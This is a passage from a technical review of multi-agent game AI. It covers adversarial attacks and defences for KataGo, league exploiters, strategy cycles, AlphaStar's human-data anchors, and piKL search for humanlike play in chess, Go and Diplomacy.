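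In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by attacking each one again. The first was KataGo's own later networks, which had trained on more cyclic positions. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, in case the design of KataGo's network caused the weakness.

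| Defence | Attack | Visits by the defended program | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the defended program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic adversary | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Cyclic positions, to December 2023 | Non-cyclic "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Cyclic positions, to May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
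| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary that skipped the earlier rounds | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic adversary | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The compute figures include training any earlier adversary that the attacker started from. The last figure is high because the transformer program had trained only briefly. Adapting the existing adversary to it took less compute than training the program itself.

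The defences helped. The adversary that skipped the earlier rounds won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Every defended program still lost to some form of cyclic attack. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. Amateurs can defend against all these attacks almost every time.

The nine rounds also show that a weak exploiter can make an agent look safe. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the programs they had trained to beat, so those programs seemed more robust. But the ninth adversary, which trained for longer, beat all of those programs, even when they searched extensively. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training. The same may be true of AlphaStar's main exploiters late in training, since ROA-Star's directed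 exploiters stayed competitive with their own main agent.

### What carries over to leagues

KataGo trained by self-play, not in a league like AlphaStar's. It faced no exploiters until people discovered the cyclic attack, and its training did not penalize it for departing from human play. The Go results therefore do not show that a league would have missed the weakness. Wang and colleagues name AlphaStar's league and policy-space response oracles among methods that may be more robust than self-play.

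Two findings do apply to leagues. KataGo, like DORA in two-player Diplomacy, was superhuman but still highly exploitable. The nine rounds also showed that a good record against earlier exploiters did not protect it from new ones. Those rounds resemble a main agent and a main exploiter taking turns, though a full league uses several exploiters at once and resets them to find different attacks.

Direct tests of opponent variety have mostly used small games. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, trained agents against 20 to 80 opponents at once in a simple game of laser tag. New adversaries needed more training to beat these agents than to beat agents trained by self-play, and generally more still when the population was larger, although the results were noisy. Each opponent trained for as long as the main agent, so with 80 opponents the total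 was 81 times the agent's own training steps. In a second game, using more than two opponents brought no significant improvement.

*Learning to Contest* (2026) found a clearer benefit in a resource-sharing game. On its measure of exploitability, an unprotected group scored 6, agents trained against a fixed adversary scored 1.90 to 2.24, and agents trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters scored 1.20 to 1.51. Results were less encouraging in the larger fighting game described earlier, where Ding reports that people could beat the trained agents rather consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks.

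Exploiters need a further restriction when players share some of their rewards. An exploiter trained only to lower its partner's score can do so by refusing to play. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) tested such exploiters in a coin-collecting game. They reduced every agent's score to zero by collecting no coins, which revealed nothing about the agents' weaknesses. Rational policy gradient restricts exploiters to rational play, and exploiters trained this way did find weaknesses.

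### Why exploiters cannot cover every strategy

Even a large league leaves gaps because there are so many possible strategies. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) arranges strategies by strength along the vertical axis of a spinning top. The width at each height represents the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among strategies of similar strength. The top is widest in the middle, because there are many mediocre ways to play, and narrows towards the best strategies.

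Their proof that long cycles exist uses strategies that identify themselves. Suppose each player can use its opening moves to send one of 2ⁿ labels while both sides can still win. Each player sends its strategy's label, reads the opponent's, and looks up in a table whether to win or lose. The table can contain any pattern of results, including one giant cycle. In Go, players can send about 1,000 bits through the order in which they place stones on their own halves of the board, so a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies exists. Their estimate for ten minutes of StarCraft is 36,000 bits or more. These strategies are artificial and weak, and people would rarely play them, but they show that no league could list every possible opponent.

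A league may need to cover only the strategies near its agents' current level. In the simplest version of this idea, strategies fall into layers, and each strategy beats everything in the layers below. Agents keep improving if the pool of opponents is at least as large as the layer they have to get through. Calculating that size requires examining the whole game, which would be enough to solve it. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) tested the idea on human chess data and found that the pool size needed did not always match the size of the largest group of strategies that beat one another in cycles.

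KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the cyclic adversary, and the cyclic adversary beats KataGo. If each player counts as one strategy, all three must be in the same layer, because a cycle cannot cross layers. That layer therefore spans amateur to superhuman play. A pool of opponents near KataGo's general strength could easily leave out the adversary.

Czarnecki and colleagues also give a less strict account that groups strategies into "Nash clusters". The first cluster contains the strategies that appear in an equilibrium of the whole game, the next contains those in an equilibrium of what remains, and so on. If a training pool contains a whole cluster, a new policy that beats every member must belong to a better cluster. Exploiters can therefore help by adding strategies that the pool lacks. But a better cluster is only better as a mixture, and its individual members can still lose to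 weaker strategies. Rock, paper and scissors all belong to the best cluster of their game, yet each loses to one of the others.

### Known exploiters and the worst case

An agent that beats every known exploiter may still have no useful bound on its worst case. If E is the set of exploiters found so far, the agent's true worst win rate satisfies

min over all opponents ≤ min over opponents in E.

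Finding another exploiter can lower the upper bound on an agent's worst win rate or leave it unchanged. After nine rounds of training against adversaries, KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games to them. A new adversary then won 91% of games against it at 512 visits, so KataGo's worst win rate at that setting was at most 9%.

Bounding an agent's worst case requires a guarantee that covers opponents nobody has trained. A computer can calculate the best response to an agent exactly in small games, but this is infeasible in large ones, so Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) train an approximate best response in *Approximate Exploitability*. Their method converges to the exact answer in small games, but in large games it gives only a lower bound on exploitability, as do the exploiters trained against DORA.

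Tseng and colleagues therefore also measure robustness by the computation needed to train a successful attacker. Winning half the games against an agent never requires more computation than training the agent did, because an equally strong copy would win half. Beating a robust agent that often should take nearly as much computation as training it, but several of the defended KataGo networks lost most of their games to adversaries trained with less than a tenth of the networks' own training computation. These measurements are upper limits, since someone may find an attack that needs less computation.

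## Human game records in AlphaStar's training

An exploiter finds only the weaknesses that its training leads it to, and those depend on where it starts. Every agent in AlphaStar's league started from a network that imitated human players. Vinyals and colleagues used records of human games to train that network, to penalise agents for moving away from it, and to reward the main agents for following strategies that people had used.

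### Learning to imitate players

The records were 971,000 replays of StarCraft II games by players rated above 3,500, roughly the top 22%. DeepMind trained one network per race to predict each player's next action. The training loss was the KL divergence between the human action and the network's probabilities. A replay shows only one action *a* in each situation, so the human side of the comparison gives that action a probability of 1, and the divergence reduces to

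1 · ln( 1 / π(a) ) = −ln π(a).

The loss is 0.69 if the network gave the player's actual choice a probability of 50%, and 4.61 if it gave that choice 1%. Over many games, the network minimizes its average loss by matching how often people choose each action in similar situations.

The network also received a summary of the player's strategy in that game, which Vinyals and colleagues call the statistic z. It contains the build order, which lists the first 20 buildings and units the player made, and cumulative statistics on which units, buildings, effects and upgrades were present during the game. With z, the network can learn how someone with a particular plan behaves, instead of blending all plans together. In 10% of cases, the researchers set z to zero, so the network also learned to play without a given plan.

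They then trained the networks further on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200. This raised the networks' win rate against Elite, the strongest built-in program that does not cheat, from 87% to 96% in games between two Protoss players. On Battle.net, the finished networks reached ratings of 3,947 for Terran, 3,607 for Protoss and 3,544 for Zerg. The networks had learned the variety of human play, since they could build every unit in the game and their strategies varied from game to game. But they were rated more than 2,000 points below the players in those 16,000 games, and under Battle.net's rating model, a player that far behind almost never wins.

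A useful imitation network may need far fewer games. *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes a separate StarCraft II agent that also combined imitation with a league. Imitation networks trained with the same settings on 4,638, 15,579 and 105,034 replays all peaked at win rates slightly above 70% against the Elite program. The players' skill mattered more. A network trained on 17,173 games by players rated above 5,300 peaked at around 85%, about ten points higher than one trained on a similar number of games with a rating cut-off of 4,300. However, the win rate against one program doesn't measure how varied a network's play is, and a small set of replays may lack the rare strategies that AlphaStar's designers wanted to keep.

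### The penalty and the strategy rewards

Reinforcement learning can quickly lose such strategies. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries flying units, it uses them badly at first and loses more often, so training makes it less likely to use them again. The agent would discover that flying units are worthwhile only if it happened to take a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps.

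AlphaStar's training therefore kept the imitation network as a fixed anchor policy τ. In outline, the loss that each agent tried to reduce was

L = L_win + L_z + λ · KL(π, τ) − β · H(π).

L_win is the loss for winning, and L_z is the loss for following z, where it applies. The third term, weighted by the anchor strength λ, grows as the agent's policy π moves away from τ. H(π), weighted by β, is the entropy of the agent's policy, which is high when the agent spreads its choices over many actions.

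The agent receives the win reward only at the end of the game, while the penalty applies throughout. An agent that stopped building flying units would be penalized in every situation where people sometimes build them. The penalty therefore keeps the probability of building them above zero, so the agent still plays some games in which it can learn to use them.

The third use of human data is to give the main agents a whole plan to follow. The training program draws a z at random from the human games, shows it to the agent, and scores how closely the agent follows it. For the build order, the score depends on the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list into the other. If the human order begins pylon, gateway, assimilator, cybernetics core, and the agent builds a second gateway before the assimilator, removing the extra gateway restores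 the human order, so the distance is 1. For the cumulative statistics, the score depends on the Hamming distance, which counts the entries that differ. If the human game included an upgrade that the agent never researched, and the agent built one type of unit that the human didn't, the distance is 2.

Each type of reward has a 25% chance of being active. If the program draws the two independently, both are active about 6% of the time and neither is active about 56% of the time. The agent predicts its future score separately for each reward, so the strategy rewards do not distort its estimate of whether it will win. In the ladder games, DeepMind gave the agents no z, and they chose their own strategies.

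The edit distance treats every item on the list alike, which is the flaw that ROA-Star's stricter reward was meant to correct.

### Human play in the opponents

DeepMind (2019) states that league training began only with agents trained by supervised learning, not with agents from earlier experiments. Resets also repeatedly returned the exploiters to human play. Each main exploiter went at most about a day between resets, so it restarted more than 40 times in the full run.

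Human data shaped both the main agents' own style and the attacks they learned to resist. An exploiter that starts from human play, is penalized for departing from it and has a day to find a weakness will mostly find improved versions of human attacks. This training suits an agent that will face people on a ladder, but it gives less protection against strategies that people do not use, such as the cyclic attack on KataGo.

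### What each use of human data added

Vinyals and colleagues measured the contribution of human data by adding one use of it at a time. They ran these tests in the same small Protoss-only setting as the league comparisons, without exploiters.

| Use of human data | Elo | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 149 | – |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 | +787 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation network | 1020 | +84 |
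| The same, with the KL penalty | 1400 | +380 |
| The same, with z | 1540 | +140 |

On this scale, a program that never acts has an Elo of 0, the game's "Very Easy" program has 418 and its "Elite" program has 603. The agent trained without human data was therefore weaker than the "Very Easy" program, which is meant for beginners.

Reinforcement learning from the imitation network gained only 84 points over pure imitation, but adding the penalty raised the gain to 464. The restriction most likely helped because the agent would otherwise have abandoned strategies before learning to play them well.

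The experiment cannot show how strong an agent without human data would eventually become, because its 10¹⁰ training steps are about 5% of what one agent received in the full league. The order of the additions also affects the size of each gain. The researchers did not test z without the penalty, so some of the 380 points may come from variety that z could also have supplied. The test opponents were league agents and agents trained to follow human strategies, which favours agents that learned from human play. That bias can hardly explain a rating below the Very Easy program, but it could have enlarged the smaller gains.

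The ratings measure strength, which fits the researchers' aims. They wanted human data to help agents explore, keep a variety of strategies, and play robustly against what people are likely to do. They did not test whether people could understand or predict AlphaStar's decisions. They also did not test whether it could cooperate, since a two-player match does not require cooperation.

SCC gives some idea of how far such an agent moves from its human starting point. It won every test match against human players, including two best-of-three matches against top professionals. According to those players, it had learned to play much like people do but also used strategies that are rare in human games.

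### Human habits and imposed limits

AlphaStar's play also resembled human play because DeepMind limited how fast it could act and what it could see. A monitoring program allowed at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. The agent saw full details only within a movable camera view, as people do. It reacted about 110 milliseconds after receiving an observation, and it chose in advance when to look again, on average after 370 milliseconds. In the ladder games, it acted less often on average than its human opponents for all three races.

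AlphaStar still had some advantages over people under these limits. It could select any set of units anywhere on the map, and it could target locations outside the camera view more accurately than a person. Vinyals and colleagues write that the agent does not seem to exploit these abilities in practice, "because of the human prior". This explanation is plausible because people in the replays could not act in these ways, so the imitation network would rarely do so, and the penalty discourages an agent from starting.

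The evidence for it is thin, though. The researchers cite Dario Wünsch, a professional player and co-author, who said that AlphaStar had excellent control but did not feel superhuman, and that the game felt fair. They did not report how often agents trained without the penalty used the extra abilities. Wünsch also credited the limits for much of the change since the exhibition matches of December 2018, when an earlier version with no camera restriction and looser action limits beat him and another professional 5–0 each.

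The monitoring program blocks an action no matter how useful it would be, whereas a penalty only discourages the action, and a large enough gain in win rate can outweigh it. The action limit even seems to have helped training. Agents with a higher limit had a lower Elo, possibly because they focused more on refining unit control and less on learning varied strategies.

### Superhuman play without human games

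Other agents have since beaten the best players of complex games without any human records. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) studies Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. The pieces can be arranged in over 10³³ ways, and a player learns what an opposing piece is only when it fights. The revised paper, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, names the agent Ataraxos and reports that training it cost under $8,000.

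Ataraxos learned from 163 million games against itself. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them. The penalty for the second network has the same form as AlphaStar's, but its anchor is nearly random play: it picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for it. If an anchor gives each of *n* moves the probability 1/*n*, then

D_KL(π ‖ τ) = ln n − H(π).

Such a penalty depends only on how predictable the agent is, not on which moves it prefers. Suppose a position has ten legal moves, and people play two of them 49.6% of the time each and the other eight 0.1% of the time each.

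| Agent's policy | Divergence from human play | Divergence from random play |
|---|---|---|
| Same as people | 0 | 1.55 |
| Always the same popular move | 0.70 | 2.30 |
| Always the same rare move | 6.91 | 2.30 |
| All ten moves equally often | 3.36 | 0 |

The human anchor penalizes the rare move about ten times as heavily as the popular one, while the random anchor penalizes both equally. The random anchor is there to stabilize training. In a game with hidden information, a good policy has to mix its moves, and without an anchor, self-play can cycle as the policy keeps reacting to its own changes. Sokota and colleagues start with a strong penalty and large changes to the policy, then reduce both. When they weakened the penalty too quickly, the agent improved fast at first but became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

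During a game, Ataraxos uses another network to guess the hidden pieces, plays out candidate moves, and adjusts its policy for the current position. A second penalty keeps the adjusted policy near the one it learned in self-play. Without this penalty, its Elo fell from 2218 to 1733, below the 2095 it reached without search, because the search exploited quirks of its own network that other opponents do not share. An anchor can therefore be essential to strong play even if it contains no human data.

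Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, had time to prepare between games, and earned extra money for wins and draws. He therefore had a much better chance of finding a weakness than AlphaStar's anonymous opponents did. Twenty games against one person still cannot rule out a flaw that a trained exploiter would find.

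The agent did not play like a human. Players found it harder to identify its pieces from their movements than a human opponent's. It put its flag in back corners that people consider difficult to defend and tried bluffs they consider far too risky. When behind, it stalled and harassed its opponent in ways that some players call rude.

Generals.io, a simple real-time strategy game on a grid, is a closer comparison to StarCraft II than Stratego is. Players expand their territory, build up armies and try to capture the opponent's general, and they can see only the squares next to their own. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for seven days on four graphics processors. It played only against its current self, without human games or a league, and was rewarded only for the final result. In a two-month test on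 the public ladder, it was first in all ten weekly rankings and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

The agent faced the exploration problem that AlphaStar had solved with human data. Two random players almost never capture a general that starts at least 17 steps away, so they get no signal to learn from. Straka and colleagues began with generals 2 to 6 steps apart and widened the distance in five stages, moving to the next stage once the agent won at least 60% of its games against a random player. They also tried penalties that kept the agent near simple hand-written policies, but these did not improve on a plain entropy bonus.

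StarCraft II offers no such obvious shortcut, and it has far more possible actions, about 10²⁶ per step in AlphaStar's action format, compared with fewer than 5,000 per turn in Generals.io. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a game closer to StarCraft II in complexity, without human games, but its designers guided it instead with detailed hand-designed rewards.

### What a two-player zero-sum game requires

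An exact equilibrium policy is safe against every opponent in a balanced two-player zero-sum game, so human records are not necessary for strength in principle. Ataraxos shows that they are not necessary for stable training either. Their value is in making exploration practical, and it depends on whether the designer has a substitute, such as easier starting positions, hand-designed rewards or a very fast simulator. Nobody has shown that such a substitute would be enough for StarCraft II at AlphaStar's scale, and the ablation suggests that training without human data would be much harder.

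Human game records also affect which weaknesses training fixes first. Training is limited, and a league that starts from human play uses it to prepare agents for attacks that people might use. AlphaStar could still lose to an attack as well known as the cannon rush.

A designer who wants an agent to play like a person, for instance as a practice opponent, needs human data or some other description of human play, because the reward for winning does not favour human habits. Being hard to read helps an agent in Stratego but can hurt it in a cooperative game. Sokota and colleagues applied the same methods to Hanabi and averaged a record 24.86 out of 25 points with three players, but all three were copies of the same agent, so the score does not measure how well it plays with people.

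## Search that is penalised for leaving human play

A clone of human players is usually weaker than the people it copies, while an agent trained by self-play may ignore their conventions. Jacob and colleagues tried to avoid both problems with a method called piKL. Before each move, the agent searches for actions with a high expected reward, and the search penalises departures from a cloned human policy. piKL applies this penalty during the game, whereas AlphaStar applied its penalty during training.

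### The penalised reward

For a policy π, an anchor policy τ and an anchor strength λ, the agent maximises

U(π) = u(π) − λ · D_KL(π ‖ τ),

where u(π) is the expected reward. Suppose first that the other players' policies are fixed, so that each action *a* has a known value u(a), and u(π) = Σ π(a) u(a). The best policy is then

π*(a) = τ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of τ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ) over all actions and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

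To see why, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives u(a) = λ ln(π*(a)/τ(a)) + λ ln Z. Putting this into the definition of U makes the terms with τ cancel and leaves

U(π) = λ ln Z − λ · D_KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy does better.

The search therefore multiplies the probability that a person would choose each action by a factor that grows with the action's value. Suppose an agent has three actions with values 1.0, 0.8 and 0, and people choose them 1%, 60% and 39% of the time.

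| Policy | First action (value 1.0) | Second action (value 0.8) | Third action (value 0) | Expected reward | KL divergence from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1% | 60% | 39% | 0.49 | 0 |
| λ = 1 | 2% | 76% | 22% | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| λ = 0.1 | 11% | 89% | 0.02% | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| λ = 0.01 | almost 100% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 1.00 | 4.61 |

At λ = 0.1, the agent almost never plays the worthless third action, but it still plays the popular second action more often than the slightly better first one. People choose the second action 60 times as often as the first. The first action is worth 0.2 more, so the agent plays it more often than the second only when exp(0.2/λ) is greater than 60, which requires λ below about 0.05.

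Since λ converts divergence into reward, its effect depends on the scale of the game's rewards. If a designer doubles every reward, λ must also double for the policy to stay the same.

### When all players adjust together

In Diplomacy, the value of an order depends on what the other six players do at the same time, and a strong agent has to expect them to look for good orders too. Jacob and colleagues' piKL-hedge algorithm for such games simulates all the players at once and lets them adjust to one another over many rounds.

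In each round, every simulated player draws an action from its current policy. Each player then calculates what each of its own actions would have earned against the others' choices and updates a running average. If ū(a) is the average for action *a* after t rounds, the player's next policy is

π(a) ∝ exp( (ū(a) + λ ln τ(a)) / (λ + 1/(ηt)) ),

where η is a learning rate and ∝ means "in proportion to". In early rounds, the denominator is large and the policy stays close to uniform. As t grows, 1/(ηt) shrinks towards zero, and the formula turns into τ(a) · exp(ū(a)/λ). This is the earlier solution, with values averaged over what the other players have done so far. When the rounds are over, the agent takes the average of its policies and draws its real move from that. With λ = 0, the procedure is an older algorithm called Hedge.

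In the two-driver example from the first section, people keep right 95% of the time, so the odds of keeping right are 19 to 1. If the other driver always keeps left, the best penalised reply at λ = 0.5 has odds of 19 · exp(−2) = 2.6, so it still keeps right 72% of the time. If both drivers continue to adjust to each other in this way, they end up keeping right 99% of the time. A driver who keeps right that often would score 0.94 with people, compared with 0.905 for a perfect clone of human play.

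At λ = 0.1, the odds that a driver keeps right when the other keeps left are 19 · exp(−10), or less than one in a thousand. Two drivers who both keep left would therefore stay there, so the search can still end in the wrong convention. But left and right are equally good when piKL-hedge begins, so even an anchor too weak to move drivers off the left tips them towards the right at the start, unless chance in the first few draws outweighs it.

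### Two theorems

Jacob and colleagues prove one result about resemblance to the anchor and another about strength. The first holds for any number of players. After many rounds, the divergence of a player's average policy from the anchor is at most D/λ, where D is the range of possible rewards. This is because a player can always copy the anchor without penalty, so it accepts a penalty only in return for more reward, and it can gain at most D.

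The second theorem covers two-player zero-sum games. The players' average policies approach an equilibrium of the penalised game, which is also an approximate equilibrium of the original one. A player who changed policy alone could gain at most λ ln(1/τ_min), where τ_min is the lowest probability the anchor gives to any action. If the two players have different limits, the larger one applies.

A larger λ tightens the first limit and loosens the second. With the human probabilities from the example and rewards between 0 and 1, the limits are 1/λ for the divergence and 4.6λ for the possible gain. But no policy over those three actions can have a divergence above ln 100 = 4.6 anyway, and no player can gain more than 1. The first theorem therefore adds information only when λ is above about 0.22, and the second only when λ is below that. For a single player, the two thresholds are the same in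 every game. The theorems show that λ works in the intended direction, but they don't guarantee an agent that is both humanlike and hard to exploit. A policy may do much better than the limits. At λ = 0.1 in the example, the divergence is 0.61, far below the limit of 10.

Seven-player Diplomacy falls outside the second theorem, so the evidence for piKL's strength there has to come from experiments.

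### Tree search with a human prior

In chess and Go, players move in turn and see the whole board. Agents for such games often use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one pass at a time. At each position along the way, the pass follows the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · τ(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average result of the passes that tried move *a*, n(a) is the number of those passes, and N is the total number of passes through the position. The policy τ comes from a neural network, and the constant c sets how strongly τ influences the search. The search tries a move early if τ favours it, but the move's bonus shrinks with every try, so the search keeps returning to it only if its results are good. After the search, the agent chooses each move with probability proportional to how often the search tried it.

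Programs such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess and Go program, use this formula to play well. Grill and colleagues (2020) show in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* that it also amounts to a penalty for leaving τ. The shares of the passes approximate the policy that maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ · D_KL(τ ‖ π), with λ = c √N / (A + N),

where A is the number of legal moves. If τ is a clone of human players, ordinary tree search is therefore a close relative of piKL. It differs in two ways.

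The anchor weakens as the search gets longer. Jacob and colleagues leave out A when they apply the formula to their searches of about 50 passes, which makes λ about 0.29 for c = 2. With a hundred times as many passes, λ would be a tenth of that. A program that runs a long search with a human prior will therefore drift away from human play unless its designer raises c.

The two methods also differ in the direction of the divergence. The tree-search penalty, D_KL(τ ‖ π), weights each action by how often people choose it, so it mainly penalises neglecting common human moves and adds little penalty for promoting a rare one. In the three-action example, the two directions give nearly the same result at λ = 1. At λ = 0.1, the tree-search version assigns the actions probabilities of 66%, 30% and 4%, whereas piKL assigns 11%, 89% and almost zero. Jacob and colleagues report that the exact form of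 the penalty was not critical for their uses, but the same λ can produce quite different behaviour in the two methods.

### Results in chess and Go

For chess, Jacob and colleagues used Maia, a family of networks that imitate players on the website Lichess. Each network learned from roughly 10 million games between players in one rating band, such as 1900 to 1999. For Go, they trained a clone on about 73,000 professional games played up to 2014 and tested it on games from 2015 and 2016. They added a 50-pass search to each clone. The table shows how often the top choice matched the move a person played, and how often the searching agent beat the clone alone.

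| Search | Chess moves predicted (1900 band) | Chess win rate against the clone | Go moves predicted | Go win rate against the clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| c = 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| c = 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| c = 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| c = 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| c = 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

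As the anchor weakens from no search to c = 2, the agent gets stronger and resembles human play more closely. Weakening the anchor further makes the agent stronger but less like human players. Earlier work on Maia had found that tree search made predictions much worse, but it had used the settings of a standard chess engine.

Search improves prediction by only about one move in a hundred, but this is well outside the statistical error of about 0.1 percentage points. The pattern of gains also supports the explanation that people look ahead and a clone without search does not. For players in the 1100 band, the best setting added only 0.2 points. For the 1900 band, search added 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in games with 15 minutes per player and 15 extra seconds per move. Stronger players with more time presumably calculate more, so search does more to improve predictions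 of their moves.

By contrast, three versions of the self-taught KataGo, ranging from upper amateur to superhuman strength, predicted between 35% and 43% of the professionals' moves, so playing well is not enough to make an agent play like an expert.

The win rates need more caution because the opponent was the agent's own clone, which has the same tendencies and makes the elementary mistakes that search is good at exploiting. An 88% score against the clone corresponds to a lead of about 350 Elo points. The Maia network for the 1900 band plays hundreds of points below the people it imitates, so search could plausibly make up much of that shortfall, but Jacob and colleagues did not measure the searching agents' strength against people.

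### Results in Diplomacy

The Diplomacy agent looks one turn ahead. For each of the seven players, it draws up to 30 likely sets of orders from a cloned policy. Seven players with 30 options each have about 22 billion joint choices, too many to check, so the agent samples them over 512 rounds of piKL-hedge. A second network, also trained on human games, estimates how good each resulting position is.

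Jacob and colleagues measured prediction on 226 human games and strength in matches of one agent against six clones. Equal play would earn 14.3%.

| Agent | Score against six clones |
|---|---|
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.1 | 21.1% |
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.01 | 44.2% |
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.001 | 52.7% |
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.00001 | 46.9% |
| Hedge (no penalty) | 46.5% |

At λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as accurately as the clone did, and Jacob and colleagues report that it scored 1.4 times as high. At λ = 0.001, it scored six points more than Hedge, the unpenalised search, and its prediction accuracy was about 6% higher. Unlike in chess and Go, no setting clearly predicted people better than the clone alone.

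Even the unpenalised search chose only among orders that the clone had proposed, so humanlike candidates were not enough to make the final choices humanlike. Agents trained by reinforcement learning were much worse at predicting human orders. DORA predicted 29.1% of them, and a related agent whose training started from human games predicted 37.8%.

The advantage in score was smaller against mixed opponents. When Jacob and colleagues drew all seven players at random from a pool of eight programs, some humanlike and others closer to equilibrium play, piKL-hedge with λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9% and the best unpenalised agent averaged 31.3%. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance. In a similar pool, the agent with λ = 0.1, which stays as close to human play as the clone does, averaged only 15.6%, far below the strongest agents, at least against other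 programs.

### Why a weak anchor can raise the score

A penalty normally lowers the score it is traded off against. If the search had the true value of every action against its actual opponents, the unpenalised policy would score at least as well as any other. The gain at λ = 0.001 must therefore come from errors in the search's estimates of those values.

Hedge probably mispredicts its opponents, because it treats the other six players as unpenalised optimisers, while in the main test they were models trained to imitate people. The penalty applies to every simulated player, so it also brings the agent's forecast of its opponents closer to what they will actually do. This matters more in Diplomacy than in chess, because attacks often need another player's support. Jacob and colleagues similarly suggest that a human anchor helps an agent in a population with humanlike members.

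The value estimates are another source of error. Rewards in Diplomacy run from 0 to 1, and at λ = 0.001, an action that people choose 60 times as often as another can make up for a disadvantage of only 0.004, or less than half a percentage point of expected score. A neural network's estimates could easily be wrong by that much. The anchor therefore changes the choice only between actions whose estimated values are nearly equal. At λ = 0.1, the same preference outweighs a disadvantage of 0.41, which is nearly three times an equal share of the points. This explains why the agent at that setting plays so much like the clone.

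Third, the anchor may select among conventions, as it did for the two drivers. The published comparisons do not separate these effects. One test would be to penalise only the simulated opponents for departing from human play and leave the agent's own policy free. If the score stayed high, better forecasts of the opponents would be the main cause.

### Whether people can follow humanlike play

One reason Jacob and colleagues give for their work is that people find the moves of superhuman programs hard to understand and learn from. Rautureau and Piette (2025) argue similarly in *CogniPlay* that superhuman strategies often disregard the limits of human memory and thought, so people would find a humanlike agent's strategies easier to copy. This is plausible, but the usual measure, the share of human moves that a program predicts, does not test it.

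In the three-action example, the clone and the agents at λ = 1 and λ = 0.1 all choose the second action most often. Each would therefore predict 60% of human decisions, although the agent at λ = 0.1 almost never takes an action that people choose 39% of the time. Jacob and colleagues also used a stricter measure, based on the probability given to each human move. Search improved the chess and Go clones on that measure too, so their result does not depend on counting only top choices.

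Average accuracy can also hide the moves that matter most. An agent that played like a person on 49 moves and then made one baffling, decisive move would lose at most two percentage points of accuracy. The test positions come from games between people, but an agent playing its own games may reach positions that people rarely see. Accuracy measures how well the program predicts people's moves, whereas the claim is about how well people can predict the program's moves and understand the reasons for them.

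Recent work on humanlike chess programs has mostly improved how well they predict human moves. *Chessformer* (2026) introduces the network Maia-3 and again measures success mainly by the share of human moves matched. It lists teaching and tutoring among the uses of a good predictor. *Otter* (2026) adds the last 20 moves and the remaining clock time to the model's input, on the grounds that habit, momentum and pressure affect what people play. An anchor given only the current position cannot represent these influences.

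*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) also combines a human policy with search. Carlson keeps Maia-3 unchanged and trains a small network to adjust the probabilities of its 16 most likely moves, using evaluations from the chess engine Stockfish. The network learns from human games how much weight to give these evaluations, so λ doesn't have to be set by hand. In blitz games by players rated above 3000, correct predictions rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. The benefit was greatest where Maia-3's most likely move had a tactical flaw and the human player avoided it, which again suggests that calculation explains part of expert play. Between 2500 and 2800, the improvement was under 1% on Carlson's main measure. This is weak evidence about how much those players calculate, because below 2800 Carlson supplied engine evaluations only for the slower "rapid" games, about 6% of the data.

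Carlson also found that, before filtering, chess engines and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules supplied 76% to 98% of the data for ratings above 3000. A model trained to imitate those games would have mostly imitated computers. The same problem affects any anchor built from online records.

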